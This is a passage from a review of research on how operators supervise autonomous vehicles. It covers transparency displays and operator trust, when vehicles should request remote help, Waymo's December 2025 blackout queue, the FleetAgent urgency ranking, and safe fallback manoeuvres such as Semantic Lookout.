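| Plans, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. Showing reasons helped people accept good recommendations and reject wrong ones. Showing uncertainties hardly affected how often people accepted good recommendations but helped them reject many more of the wrong ones. Neither workload nor response time increased measurably. This is the best result so far for showing all three SAT levels, although each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display.

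Related experiments were part of IMPACT, a United States military project on managing teams of uncrewed vehicles. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with the help of similar software. When the display showed more information, they performed better and their trust was better calibrated, and they did not report significantly more workload. But they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

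In an earlier IMPACT study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016), the display showed each uncertainty together with the assumption the software had made about it. For example, it was uncertain how long a search would take, and the software assumed that the missing man would be found quickly. Participants performed best with this information but rated the display as less usable. Bhaskara notes that the paper did not report whether these differences were statistically significant.

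The results for trust are mixed. Mercado and colleagues found that people trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plainest. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), which reported on two studies, found that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display added uncertainty. This need not count against showing uncertainty, because an operator who learns that a forecast rests on a guess should trust it less.

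Bhaskara found only one early study that measured situation awareness, in which Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation of the robotic mule and asked participants about its status, reasoning and likely future. People who saw the robot's reasons and predictions understood its reasoning and anticipated what would happen better than people who saw only its reasons. When the display also showed uncertainty, awareness scores did not differ significantly from those with any other display, including the best. The study therefore does not show that uncertainty did harm, although Bhaskara takes the result as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people.

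### More detail in a convoy

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that one extra detail could make oversight worse. Sixty people each guided a convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles through a simulated town while looking out for threats and answering messages. Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours over three half-hour missions, six of which were wrong. To recognise the wrong ones, participants had to check each suggestion against messages from their commander, which could report that a danger on the original route had cleared.

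Each participant belonged to one of three equal groups. The first learned only that RoboLeader recommended a route change. The second also learned the reason, such as dense fog. The third learned the reason and how many hours earlier the report of it had arrived.

According to Bhaskara's account of the results, the second group accepted significantly fewer wrong detours than either of the other groups. The third group did not do significantly better than the first, so adding the age of the report cancelled most of the benefit of giving the reason. The groups did not differ in how often they rejected good detours.

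The second group, which was best at catching RoboLeader's mistakes, gave it the lowest trust score. The third group gave it the highest, and the difference between the two groups was significant. Choosing a display by trust alone would therefore have meant choosing one whose users were worse at catching mistakes.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about conditions on the suggested detour. With this information, seeing the reasons made little difference, perhaps because people could compare the routes for themselves. Adding the age of the report again appeared to make people decide faster and perform worse.

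This seems to conflict with the advice to show operators how old their data are. The time of the report was only a single line, so its length can hardly have overwhelmed anyone. Wright and colleagues blame its ambiguity. Fog reported six hours ago may have cleared or thickened, and operators can't tell which from the number alone. The age of a position report is more useful, because a display can use it to show the area where the vehicle could now be.

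### Two hundred missions with imperfect advice

Wright and colleagues could observe only six responses to wrong advice per person. Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have since run experiments that record many more per person. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 short missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Rain and other local conditions could change these figures.

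Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. The simpler display showed how much weight the software gave each criterion. The more detailed one added charts of its calculations and the conditions it had included, so a careful student could spot the mistake.

The 64 students who received no extra information about the software's confidence accepted 85 per cent of good advice with the simpler display and 91 per cent with the detailed one. They rejected 72 and 73 per cent of wrong advice, respectively. The table converts these rates into results per 100 missions.

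| | Simpler display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 64 | 68 |
| Good advice rejected | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

The detailed display raised overall accuracy from 82 to 86 per cent. In practice missions before the experiment, the same students had chosen correctly 84 per cent of the time without advice. The comparison is rough because the practice came first, but it suggests that advice with little explanation mainly saved them time.

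*Signal detection theory* helps to show why the students did not reject more wrong advice. It separates a person's ability to distinguish good advice from wrong advice, called *sensitivity* or d′, from their general tendency to agree, called *bias* or c. If H is the share of good advice they accept and F the share of wrong advice they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice.

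Calculated from the average rates above, d′ rises from 1.62 to 1.95 with the detailed display, which means the students became better at telling good advice from wrong advice. But c falls from −0.23 to −0.36, which means they also became more inclined to agree. With the higher d′ but the original c, they would have accepted 89 per cent of good advice and rejected 77 per cent of wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft calculated both measures for each student and found the same pattern.

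The value of such an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. Total errors in the table fall by more than a fifth, from 18 to 14. But suppose that rejecting a good plan wastes an hour of survey time, while accepting a wrong one leads to repairs equivalent to ten lost hours. The total loss then falls by only 5 per cent, from 81 hours to 77. If accepting a wrong plan could mean losing the vehicle, the detailed display would make even less difference.

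### Reliable software, confident software and too little time

Transparency may help least when an operator has good reason to trust the software. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. When reliability was low, transparency helped participants reject wrong advice and accept good advice. When reliability was high, participants accepted wrong advice more often, and transparency did not prevent this. They may have expected the advice to be right and so not examined the reasons for it closely. Endsley's automation conundrum predicts the same problem, and a more detailed display evidently does not solve it.

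One possible remedy is to show when the software's advice is less certain. In the 2024 experiment, the other 67 students saw advice labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence. They followed the labels, rejecting 74 per cent of wrong advice marked "somewhat confident" but only 64 per cent of wrong advice marked "highly confident". The labels did not make them better at finding errors, and they were no more accurate overall than students without this information.

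Confidence information can help if low-confidence advice is probably wrong. In a study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots decided how to respond to ice on an aircraft, and the low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence level followed wrong advice less often. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well in the study but meant they also rejected it when it was right.

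Tatasciore and Loft tested the effect of time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024) by giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. With less time, participants made less accurate decisions and reported more workload. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of having less time. Giving operators reasons is therefore no substitute for warning them earlier, which also made a large difference in the ferry experiment at NTNU.

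Two further experiments tried to get people to use the detailed display more carefully. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a message asked people whose trust did not match the software's performance to take their time and check the display, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants could choose how much to see. They chose the detailed display for 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but the stakes did not affect their choice. This option did not improve accuracy either. Operators who open the explanation only for problems that look difficult will miss errors in advice that looks straightforward.

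The detailed display itself did not improve accuracy in the 2025 experiment, but it shortened decision times. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled their group's experiments, transparency improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust. The average benefit is therefore fairly well established for this type of task, but a single experiment may not show it.

People also differ in how much they benefit from transparency. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparency made people who were better at directing their attention more accurate, but did not help those who were worse at it. If tiredness reduces people's control over their attention, a display that works well at the start of a watch may become less useful towards the end, though the experiment did not test this.

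### Two reviews with different emphases

Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who had developed the SAT model, wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency for Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also from 2017, that performance had consistently improved as software became more transparent. They drew on experiments with the robotic mule and IMPACT. Bhaskara, who also considered the convoy study and other route-planning experiments, was more cautious.

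Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found that showing people the software's reasons usually improved their performance, but that adding further information did not reliably do so. In one of the route-planning experiments, people who saw both predictions and reasons used more fuel than people who saw only reasons. Bhaskara found no increase in workload and little evidence of slower responses, but noted that most studies had not tested whether people performed better because they understood the software better.

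The later systematic review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, part of the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, was more positive. It found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people responded to a system's proposals and when they supervised it. The effects varied with the task and with how well the display integrated the new information.

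The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because Van de Merwe and colleagues mainly asked whether transparency helps, while Bhaskara also asked whether each additional layer helps. The convoy experiment supports transparency in general, since showing reasons reduced misuse, but it is also evidence against adding too much. Bhaskara's question is more useful to designers, who usually have to decide what to add to an existing display.

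Neither review rules out an effect of transparency on workload. A small experiment can easily miss a modest increase, and a questionnaire at the end of a session may not detect a few seconds of overload.

### Why the results differ

Transparent displays take time to read, but some save operators more work than they add. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) cites an experiment by Helldin in which people classified targets better when they saw the software's reasons, but took longer and reported more workload. That display contained much more information than the others, and participants wanted more training with it. By contrast, the students in Western Australia became faster, probably because the charts showed them results they would otherwise have had to calculate.

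*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar benefit. Twenty-two undergraduates checked recommendations for assigning uncrewed vehicles and monitored a system that kept a vessel on course. With more transparency, accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 per cent, workload fell, and participants rated their awareness higher. But the more transparent version also showed the calculations behind each recommendation and analysed abnormal readings from the vessel. The students may have done better because the display did part of their job, rather than because they understood the software better.

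Showing the software's reasons can also make wrong advice more convincing, because neat calculations look thorough even if the software has left something out. In a 2021 experiment that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite, Bhaskara and colleagues found that greater transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from good advice. Mercado and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because their software was wrong when it lacked information that the operator had. An operator who saw its reasons could notice what was missing, which is easier than finding a mistake inside a plausible calculation.

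Task difficulty also matters. Chan describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which additional context helped only when the task was demanding. People can find the answer to an easy task without the explanation, and they may be unable to use it when they have very little time. Transparency is therefore likely to help most when a decision is too hard to make unaided but there is enough time to check it.

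### From the simulator to a long mission

Most of these experiments used students who had learned the task within a few hours, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies with experts in more realistic tasks, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally also found that transparency improves performance. In the navigation experiment, 34 navigators interpreted the decisions of a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. More transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they needed longer to understand the system's decisions. Navigators usually have time for this, but an operator would not if a drone were about to hit a wall.

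Wrong advice was also far more common in these experiments than it should be in the field. A student who completed 200 missions met 50 wrong recommendations and learned after each mission whether the software had been right. If a vehicle's plans were wrong once in 200 decisions, its operator would need 10,000 decisions to see 50 wrong plans. The operator might also never find out which plans had been poor, because a vehicle can take an unnecessary risk and still come back. The results of Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people would then examine reasons less carefully. Operators of a vehicle that rarely fails would therefore probably reject wrong plans less often than the 73 per cent rate in these experiments.

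The students' sessions were also short and busy, fitting 200 missions, training and breaks into two hours. Someone supervising a 36-hour dive may have nothing to decide for most of it. Even in the busier convoy experiment, which lasted about three and a half hours including training, Wright and colleagues excluded three of the 76 people they recruited from their results because they fell asleep.

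The most important difference in harsh environments is that operators may have nothing to check the vehicle's reasons against. In the students' task, the map showed every relevant condition, so they could see that the software had missed the rain. Mercado and colleagues made sure the information behind the recommendations was always accurate. Under ice or in smoke, operator and vehicle often depend on the same sensors. If the sonar shows a clear passage where there is a wall, the vehicle will give the clear passage as its reason for going ahead, and that explanation will be wrong even though it is complete and consistent.

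To catch such an error, operators need evidence from another source, such as a second sensor, an earlier map or another vehicle's view. The rover drivers had such evidence at the sand ripples on Mars. If a vehicle will lose contact, the best time to make this comparison is before it leaves, when operators can still change the plan. A realistic test of a display for such missions would include hours without incident, rare faults, late data and some explanations based on false readings, and would measure how many of the wrong plans operators stopped.

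## When should a vehicle ask for help, and what if many ask at once?

In the transparency experiments, a person could accept or reject every recommendation. An operator with many vehicles or a slow link cannot check every decision, so the vehicles mostly operate on their own and ask for help when they meet something they may not be able to handle. Engineers have to decide in advance what level of uncertainty should trigger a request, and what the vehicle does until someone responds.

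### Weighing an error against a wait

Asking is worthwhile if the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of asking and waiting:

p × C > A + w × W

Here p is the chance that the vehicle's own choice is wrong, and C is the loss that mistake would cause. A is the loss from asking, mainly the operator's time. W is the expected wait in minutes, and w is the loss per minute of waiting.

Suppose a survey robot in a mine reaches a patch of loose rock. It has a 5 per cent chance of getting stuck if it crosses, and freeing it would take 200 minutes of work. A request for help takes 2 minutes of the operator's time, and the robot loses a minute of surveying for each minute it waits.

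| | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 1 min | 20 min |
| Cost of asking and waiting | 3 min | 22 min |
| Expected cost of crossing unaided | 10 min | 10 min |
| Cheaper choice | Ask | Cross |
| Chance of error above which asking pays | 1.5% | 11% |

The same robot at the same rocks should ask for help when the operator is free and go ahead when the operator is busy, so it needs an estimate of how long the queue is. If it can also take an 8-minute detour, that is the best option when the queue is long.

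The result changes if a mistake would destroy the robot. If losing the robot is equivalent to losing 5,000 minutes of work, the expected loss from crossing is 250 minutes, so the robot should ask for help even if it has to wait 20 minutes.

The rule ignores how a request delays other vehicles. A 2-minute request delays every vehicle that joins the queue behind it by 2 minutes, so if ten more arrive before the queue clears, the request adds another 20 minutes to the fleet's total waiting time. A vehicle that counts only its own wait will ask too often when the operator is busiest.

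The rule also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person is wrong with probability q, asking only reduces the chance of a mistake from p to q, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × C > A + w × W

If q is 2 per cent, asking saves the mine robot an expected 6 minutes and is still worthwhile in the short queue. If q is 4 per cent, asking saves only 2 minutes and takes 3. An operator who has to judge loose rock from one dim photograph could easily be wrong that often.

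Remote assistants can give vehicles wrong information. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, US accident investigators found that a driverless Waymo taxi relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle should keep checking for hazards after it receives an answer. But it can reject bad advice only if it recognises the danger, and it may not if it asked for help because it didn't understand the scene.

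### False alarms, missed alarms and silent errors

A vehicle has to estimate p before it can use the rule. It often relies on an alarm that detects unusual conditions, but the alarm can go off when nothing is wrong or miss a real problem.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tests an alarm for autonomous boats. A vision-language model describes each camera image in one sentence. A second program converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares that list with the lists for 1,000 ordinary scenes. The alarm goes off if even the closest match is too different. The team set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of the ordinary scenes would trigger the alarm.

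The alarm caught all ten hazards in the test, which included a burning dock and floating containers that the team had edited into pictures. It also went off for about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary images. The system checks an image every one or two seconds, so a single boat would raise between 72 and 144 false alarms an hour if the errors were independent. In practice the false alarms would cluster, because successive images look alike. If one image in 1,000 showed a real hazard, about 40 of every 41 alarms would be false.

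Operators who get that many false alarms will probably stop taking them seriously, as may have happened on the *Viking Sky*. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards. Ten hazards are also too few to establish the hit rate, because an alarm that catches only 74 per cent of hazards would still catch all ten in about one test in 20.

The most dangerous errors are those the vehicle has no sign of. Its estimate of p is then close to zero, so it does not ask for help, however short the queue is. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 taxis in June 2026 after some drove into closed construction zones on freeways. This may be an example, if the cars mistook the closed road for an open one. The underwater vehicle misled by its sonar is another example.

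Requests for help don't reveal silent errors, which occur when a vehicle makes a mistake without asking for help. Besides comparing independent sensors, one way to find these errors is to have people check a random sample of the decisions the vehicle made without asking. The sample must be large, because even if people find no mistakes in 100 decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

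### Why average demand is a poor guide

Suppose 100 vehicles each ask for help once every 100 minutes on average, and each request takes one minute to answer. The operators receive an average of ten requests every ten minutes. If the vehicles ask independently of one another, they make more than 20 requests in only about one ten-minute period in 600. Two operators can together answer 20 requests in ten minutes, so they would almost always keep up.

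Suppose a storm causes every vehicle to ask for help within the same ten minutes. The operators receive 100 requests, and the last vehicle waits about 50 minutes. If such a storm comes once a month, it raises the average number of requests by only 0.2 per cent, so a manager who plans staffing from the monthly average would hardly notice it.

Sharing operators across a large fleet works well as long as the vehicles have unrelated problems, because they usually need help at different times. A storm, a jammed satellite signal or a faulty software update can make many vehicles need help at once. The same event can also damage the link between vehicles and operators. The power cut in San Francisco disrupted cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

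Under water, the communication link can delay requests even when enough operators are free. If ten vehicles share the slower acoustic channel from the earlier example and each sends one rough photograph with its request, the last photograph arrives after nearly 7 minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

What happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025 shows in detail how a single cause can overload remote help. Waymo operates driverless taxis on mapped city streets, with depots nearby and crews who can fetch a stranded car, so its figures do not carry over to vehicles under ice or in a mine.

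A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, a car first asked a person to confirm that its choice was safe. So many cars asked that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

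Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure almost certainly counts stoppages rather than cars, since one car can stop several times and Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds. Some of these cars were probably stuck in traffic, so the figure does not show how many were waiting for an answer to a request for help.

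People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching anyone at Waymo. The company told the hearing that the surge of requests had also slowed its hotline for first responders.

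Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young. They made sense then under the help-request rule. In a letter to Senator Markey that accompanies Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Waymo says that a car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed, and that it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. Asking has almost no downside if the car keeps moving and an agent is free. During the blackout, agents were no longer free and some cars stood still, so the same request had a much larger downside.

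The letter also says that Waymo plans its staffing using records of past requests, broken down by city and time of day, and forecasts of trips and mileage. Such forecasts can predict a busy Friday evening but are unlikely to account for a substation fire.

### What 70 agents could handle

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. The agents answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a common pool. Because they do not watch particular cars, the ratio is not comparable to fan-out. The 70 also include the team that deals with collisions and the police.

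Waymo has not published how long an agent takes to answer a request. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute. They would all be fully occupied if each of the 3,000 cars asked for help once every 21 minutes.

Suppose that during a blackout, 600 cars are on the road in one city, and each drives for 2 minutes between dark traffic signals and stops at every one to request help. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue cannot grow without limit. However, more and more cars stop until those still driving send requests no faster than the agents can answer.

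| Agents free to help this city | Answers per minute | Cars standing still | Time each car waits, including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 140 | 320 | 2.3 min |
| 35 | 70 | 460 | 6.6 min |
| 20 | 40 | 520 | 13 min |

Even if every agent in the world helped this one city, more than half the cars would be standing still. About 120 agents, all working constantly, could prevent a queue. But if each car asked for help at only one signal in ten, 20 agents could easily keep up, and about 15 cars would be standing still at any moment.

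The calculation does not reconstruct the blackout, because Waymo's cars did not request help at every signal and the staffing figures date from two months later. It also ignores congestion, which would slow the cars and so reduce their requests, but would make each stopped car more of an obstacle. Still, it suggests that reducing unnecessary requests would help more than any realistic increase in staff.

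### What Waymo changed, and what critics wanted

Waymo reduced the number of requests. It now gives its cars information about regional outages, and it can send instructions to the whole fleet. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the hearing that cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic signals. The company also described a new triage system and more training for its emergency hotline staff.

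When hundreds of vehicles ask the same question at once, sending one message to the whole fleet is a good way to answer. This would work equally well for robots in a mine or drones in a storm, as long as they can still receive the message. But the instruction has to be right, because an error would affect every vehicle, whereas an agent who gives one car bad advice puts only that car at risk.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He warned that stopped robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake. Suspending the service early would have kept more cars off the streets, but those already out would still have had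 to cross intersections with dark signals or find somewhere to park. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to the depots in waves.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that poor management of the queue of requests had made matters worse. Smith had seen companies that lacked adequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many came in, and argued that this could make delays spiral. Pictures from the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a boxed-in car that it can go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Smith was speculating about the cause and thought a loss of communications was also possible, but the blocked cars show why software sometimes has to treat a fleet as one system.

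Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the changes work. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo declined to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo later chose to disclose its stoppage data in a filing, but at the March hearing it still would not say how long cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars it had per remote operator, or when it would add capacity. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey asked would say how often their vehicles need help.

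Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator in its own letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available when they have too much to do. This limits how many vehicles can get into trouble at once. A survey team could likewise launch fewer vehicles when it expects bad weather, but it cannot reduce the number already under the ice.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Instructions for handling dark traffic signals would not have helped. The cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Fixing one shared cause does not protect the fleet from the next,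 so the operator also needs a way to decide which cars get help first.

### Ranking vehicles by urgency

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that ranks driverless cars by how urgently they need a person's help, without waiting for them to ask. Each car regularly sends a message containing nearby lane markings and other map features, the objects it has detected and their likely movements, and its own planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the raw camera images.

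A language model on a central server then processes the message. An added component first selects the map features and objects that matter most for the planned path, which keeps the input short. The model writes a description of the scene, an explanation and an assessment of the plan, and gives the plan an urgency score from 0 (safe and efficient) through 5 (safe but inefficient) to 10 (immediate danger). The text is meant to help operators understand the situation quickly when they switch to a new car.

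To train the model, the team needed examples of bad plans, which are rare in recordings of human drivers. They sorted the recorded manoeuvres into 15 groups, then replaced the driver's actual path with one from a different group. For example, a car that had been keeping a steady speed might instead accelerate towards the car in front. Another AI model drafted the descriptions and scores, and people corrected them.

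Peng and colleagues counted a score as a failure if it was any lower than the human-approved score, or more than 2 points higher. They treated the two errors differently because an overestimate mainly wastes an operator's time, while an underestimate can hide a car in danger.

| System | Input | Scores that failed |
|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent | Compact message | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | Text version of the message | 13.6% |
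| Qwen2.5-VL, the model FleetAgent builds on | Text version of the message | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 15.2% |

FleetAgent did best, but it still got about one score in eight wrong. The measure also treats 9 and 0 as equally wrong for a car that should have scored 10, although the operator would see a car scored 9 immediately and might never see one scored 0.

The low failure rate may be largely due to the choice of test cases. Of the 1,982 plans in the test set, 1,693 came from human drivers, who seldom plan badly. If nearly all of those deserved a score between 0 and 2, a program that gave every plan a 2 would fail on only about 15 per cent of the test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how reliably FleetAgent finds the cars in trouble. The team tested it on recorded scenes, without operators, so nobody yet knows whether it would help operators choose or decide faster.

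FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to assess a message, which is fast enough to sort a queue but too slow to prevent a collision. At 40 kilobytes, the message would also be too large for many harsher settings. It would take between 23 seconds and more than 7 minutes to send on the two acoustic links from the earlier example. An underwater vehicle would have to score the urgency of its request on board and send only the score and a short reason.

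### Vehicles that never reach the top of the list

When operators check vehicles in order of rank, they can overlook one whose score is misleadingly low. Suppose an operator has 50 vehicles and time to check only ten in the next quarter of an hour. If one vehicle is in serious danger but has a score of 2, and at least ten others always score higher, the operator will never check it. Without a ranking, the operator might have reached it by chance.

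FleetAgent could make this mistake because its message contains only what the car's software has detected. If the software misses a person on the road, the message omits that person too, and the planned path looks clear. The ranking then repeats the vehicle's error, and the operator has no reason to suspect it. The same would happen if a mine robot mistook a hole for a shadow.

A simple remedy is to raise a vehicle's score the longer nobody has looked at it. If the score rises by one point every 5 minutes, a vehicle that starts at 2 will, after 25 minutes, draw level with one newly reported at 7. This guarantees that the operator eventually looks at every vehicle, but it would be too slow for a fault that becomes irreversible after 3 minutes.

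The operator can also set aside some checks for vehicles chosen at random. If the operator makes one check a minute and reserves every fifth, each of the 50 vehicles would get a random check about once every four hours. These checks are frequent enough to show if the ranking is unreliable, but they rarely come soon enough to save a particular vehicle in trouble.

A useful ranking would estimate how much harm the operator can prevent with each minute of attention, rather than considering urgency alone. If the operator can do nothing for a drone that is about to crash, it is better to help one that can still be recovered. A relay robot with a minor fault may deserve help first if five others depend on it for contact. FleetAgent's score covers only part of this, because it measures how bad the vehicle's plan is.

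### What a vehicle does while it waits

A vehicle that asks for help may have to wait because other requests are ahead of it, the link is slow or the operator needs time to take over. It needs a fallback that remains safe for at least that long. Whether stopping is a safe fallback depends on the vehicle and where it is.

| Vehicle | If it stops | A better fallback, where available | What limits it |
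|---|---|---|---|
| Rover on firm ground | It can usually wait for days | Stopping is normally enough | Power |
| Road vehicle | It may block traffic | Pull over and park | Free space at the roadside |
| Hovering drone | It uses up its battery | Fly home or land early | Battery, safe ground |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | It cannot stay in the air | Circle in a safe area | Fuel, other aircraft |
| Ship | It drifts unless its engines hold it in place | Hold position or move to open water | Weather, depth, traffic |
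| Underwater vehicle beneath ice | It may sink, drift or rise against the ice | Return by the route it came | Battery, navigation errors |

Road vehicle companies describe similar fallbacks. Interiano, who handles government relations for the driverless truck company Aurora, says that if no remote specialist answers, a truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says in its letter that its cars can keep driving to a suitable place to pull over if they lose the connection. But during the blackout, some stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. Smith argues that merely pausing in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is not an acceptable fallback, and wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard.

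The vehicle also has to determine when to stop waiting. Waymo's stranded cars ran out of energy before the obstruction cleared. Suppose a hovering drone has 12 minutes of battery left, needs 5 to fly home and must keep 2 in reserve, so it can wait for up to 5 minutes. If the expected queue is 10 minutes, the drone should leave at once, because waiting would use power without getting it an answer. It can still receive advice on the way home.

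A problem that affects many vehicles at once can overload their fallbacks as well as their operators. If 20 drones turn back at the same moment to one landing pad and each needs a minute to land, the last must stay in the air for 20 minutes after it arrives. Planners can avoid this by giving drones different landing sites or having them turn back at different battery levels. On a narrow route through a mine, the first robot to stop may trap all the others behind it.

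### Semantic Lookout

The right fallback sometimes depends on what the hazard is. A boat should keep away from a fire, and from a flag that warns of divers, but software that measures only distances treats both as ordinary obstacles. Christensen and colleagues developed Semantic Lookout to choose a short manoeuvre in such cases and keep the boat safe until an operator takes over. They designed it to fit the draft international code for autonomous ships. They point out that stopping a vessel is not always possible and can increase the danger.

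The process begins with an alert, such as one from the anomaly alarm described above. The system takes a single image from the forward camera and marks which parts show water. It then generates short, straight paths ahead of the boat and discards any that leave the water or pass too close to something else in the image. Up to 15 numbered paths remain, and 0 stands for holding position.

A vision-language model receives the image with the numbered paths. It outputs a short description of the scene, what this implies and what the boat should do, and selects one path. The boat follows that path at 1 knot and does not choose again. If the model gives no answer or an invalid one, the boat holds its position. The operator sees the choice and the reason for it, and can override the boat with a joystick at any time. The joystick takes effect immediately, and the operator's share of control then rises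 to 100%. The overall voyage plan stays the same.

This arrangement limits the damage a mistaken model can do, since the model cannot produce a path across a dock. It can still pick the wrong path on the water, and the right manoeuvre may not be on the list. For example, the system never offers reversing as an option because the camera faces forward.

The team tested 21 combinations of models and settings on 40 harbour scenes. Ten contained a diving flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The flags and people were real, and an image generator added the fires and signs. For each scene, at least 11 people marked the options they found acceptable and the one they thought was best.

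| Method | Chose an acceptable option | Chose one of the best options |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout, best model | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The best model did better than the fixed rules, but in about a third of the scenes it made a choice that people did not find acceptable. The comparison also somewhat overstates its advantage, because the team used the same 40 scenes to pick the best of the 21 combinations. With so few scenes, the true rate of acceptable choices could be anywhere from 52 to 80 per cent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

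The models had most trouble with hazards that looked small in the image. They often mistook a diving flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy, but nearly always recognised a fire. They were also better at describing a scene than at choosing a path through it, so a vehicle may choose a poor manoeuvre even when the explanation on the operator's screen is sensible.

For the ten fire scenes, the team simulated the first minute after the choice. On average, Semantic Lookout moved the boat 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. Semantic Lookout's results varied widely, from 19.5 metres further away in one scene to nearly a metre closer in another. During the first 10 seconds, the average distance shrank slightly, so holding position would have been just as good if an operator could take over that quickly.

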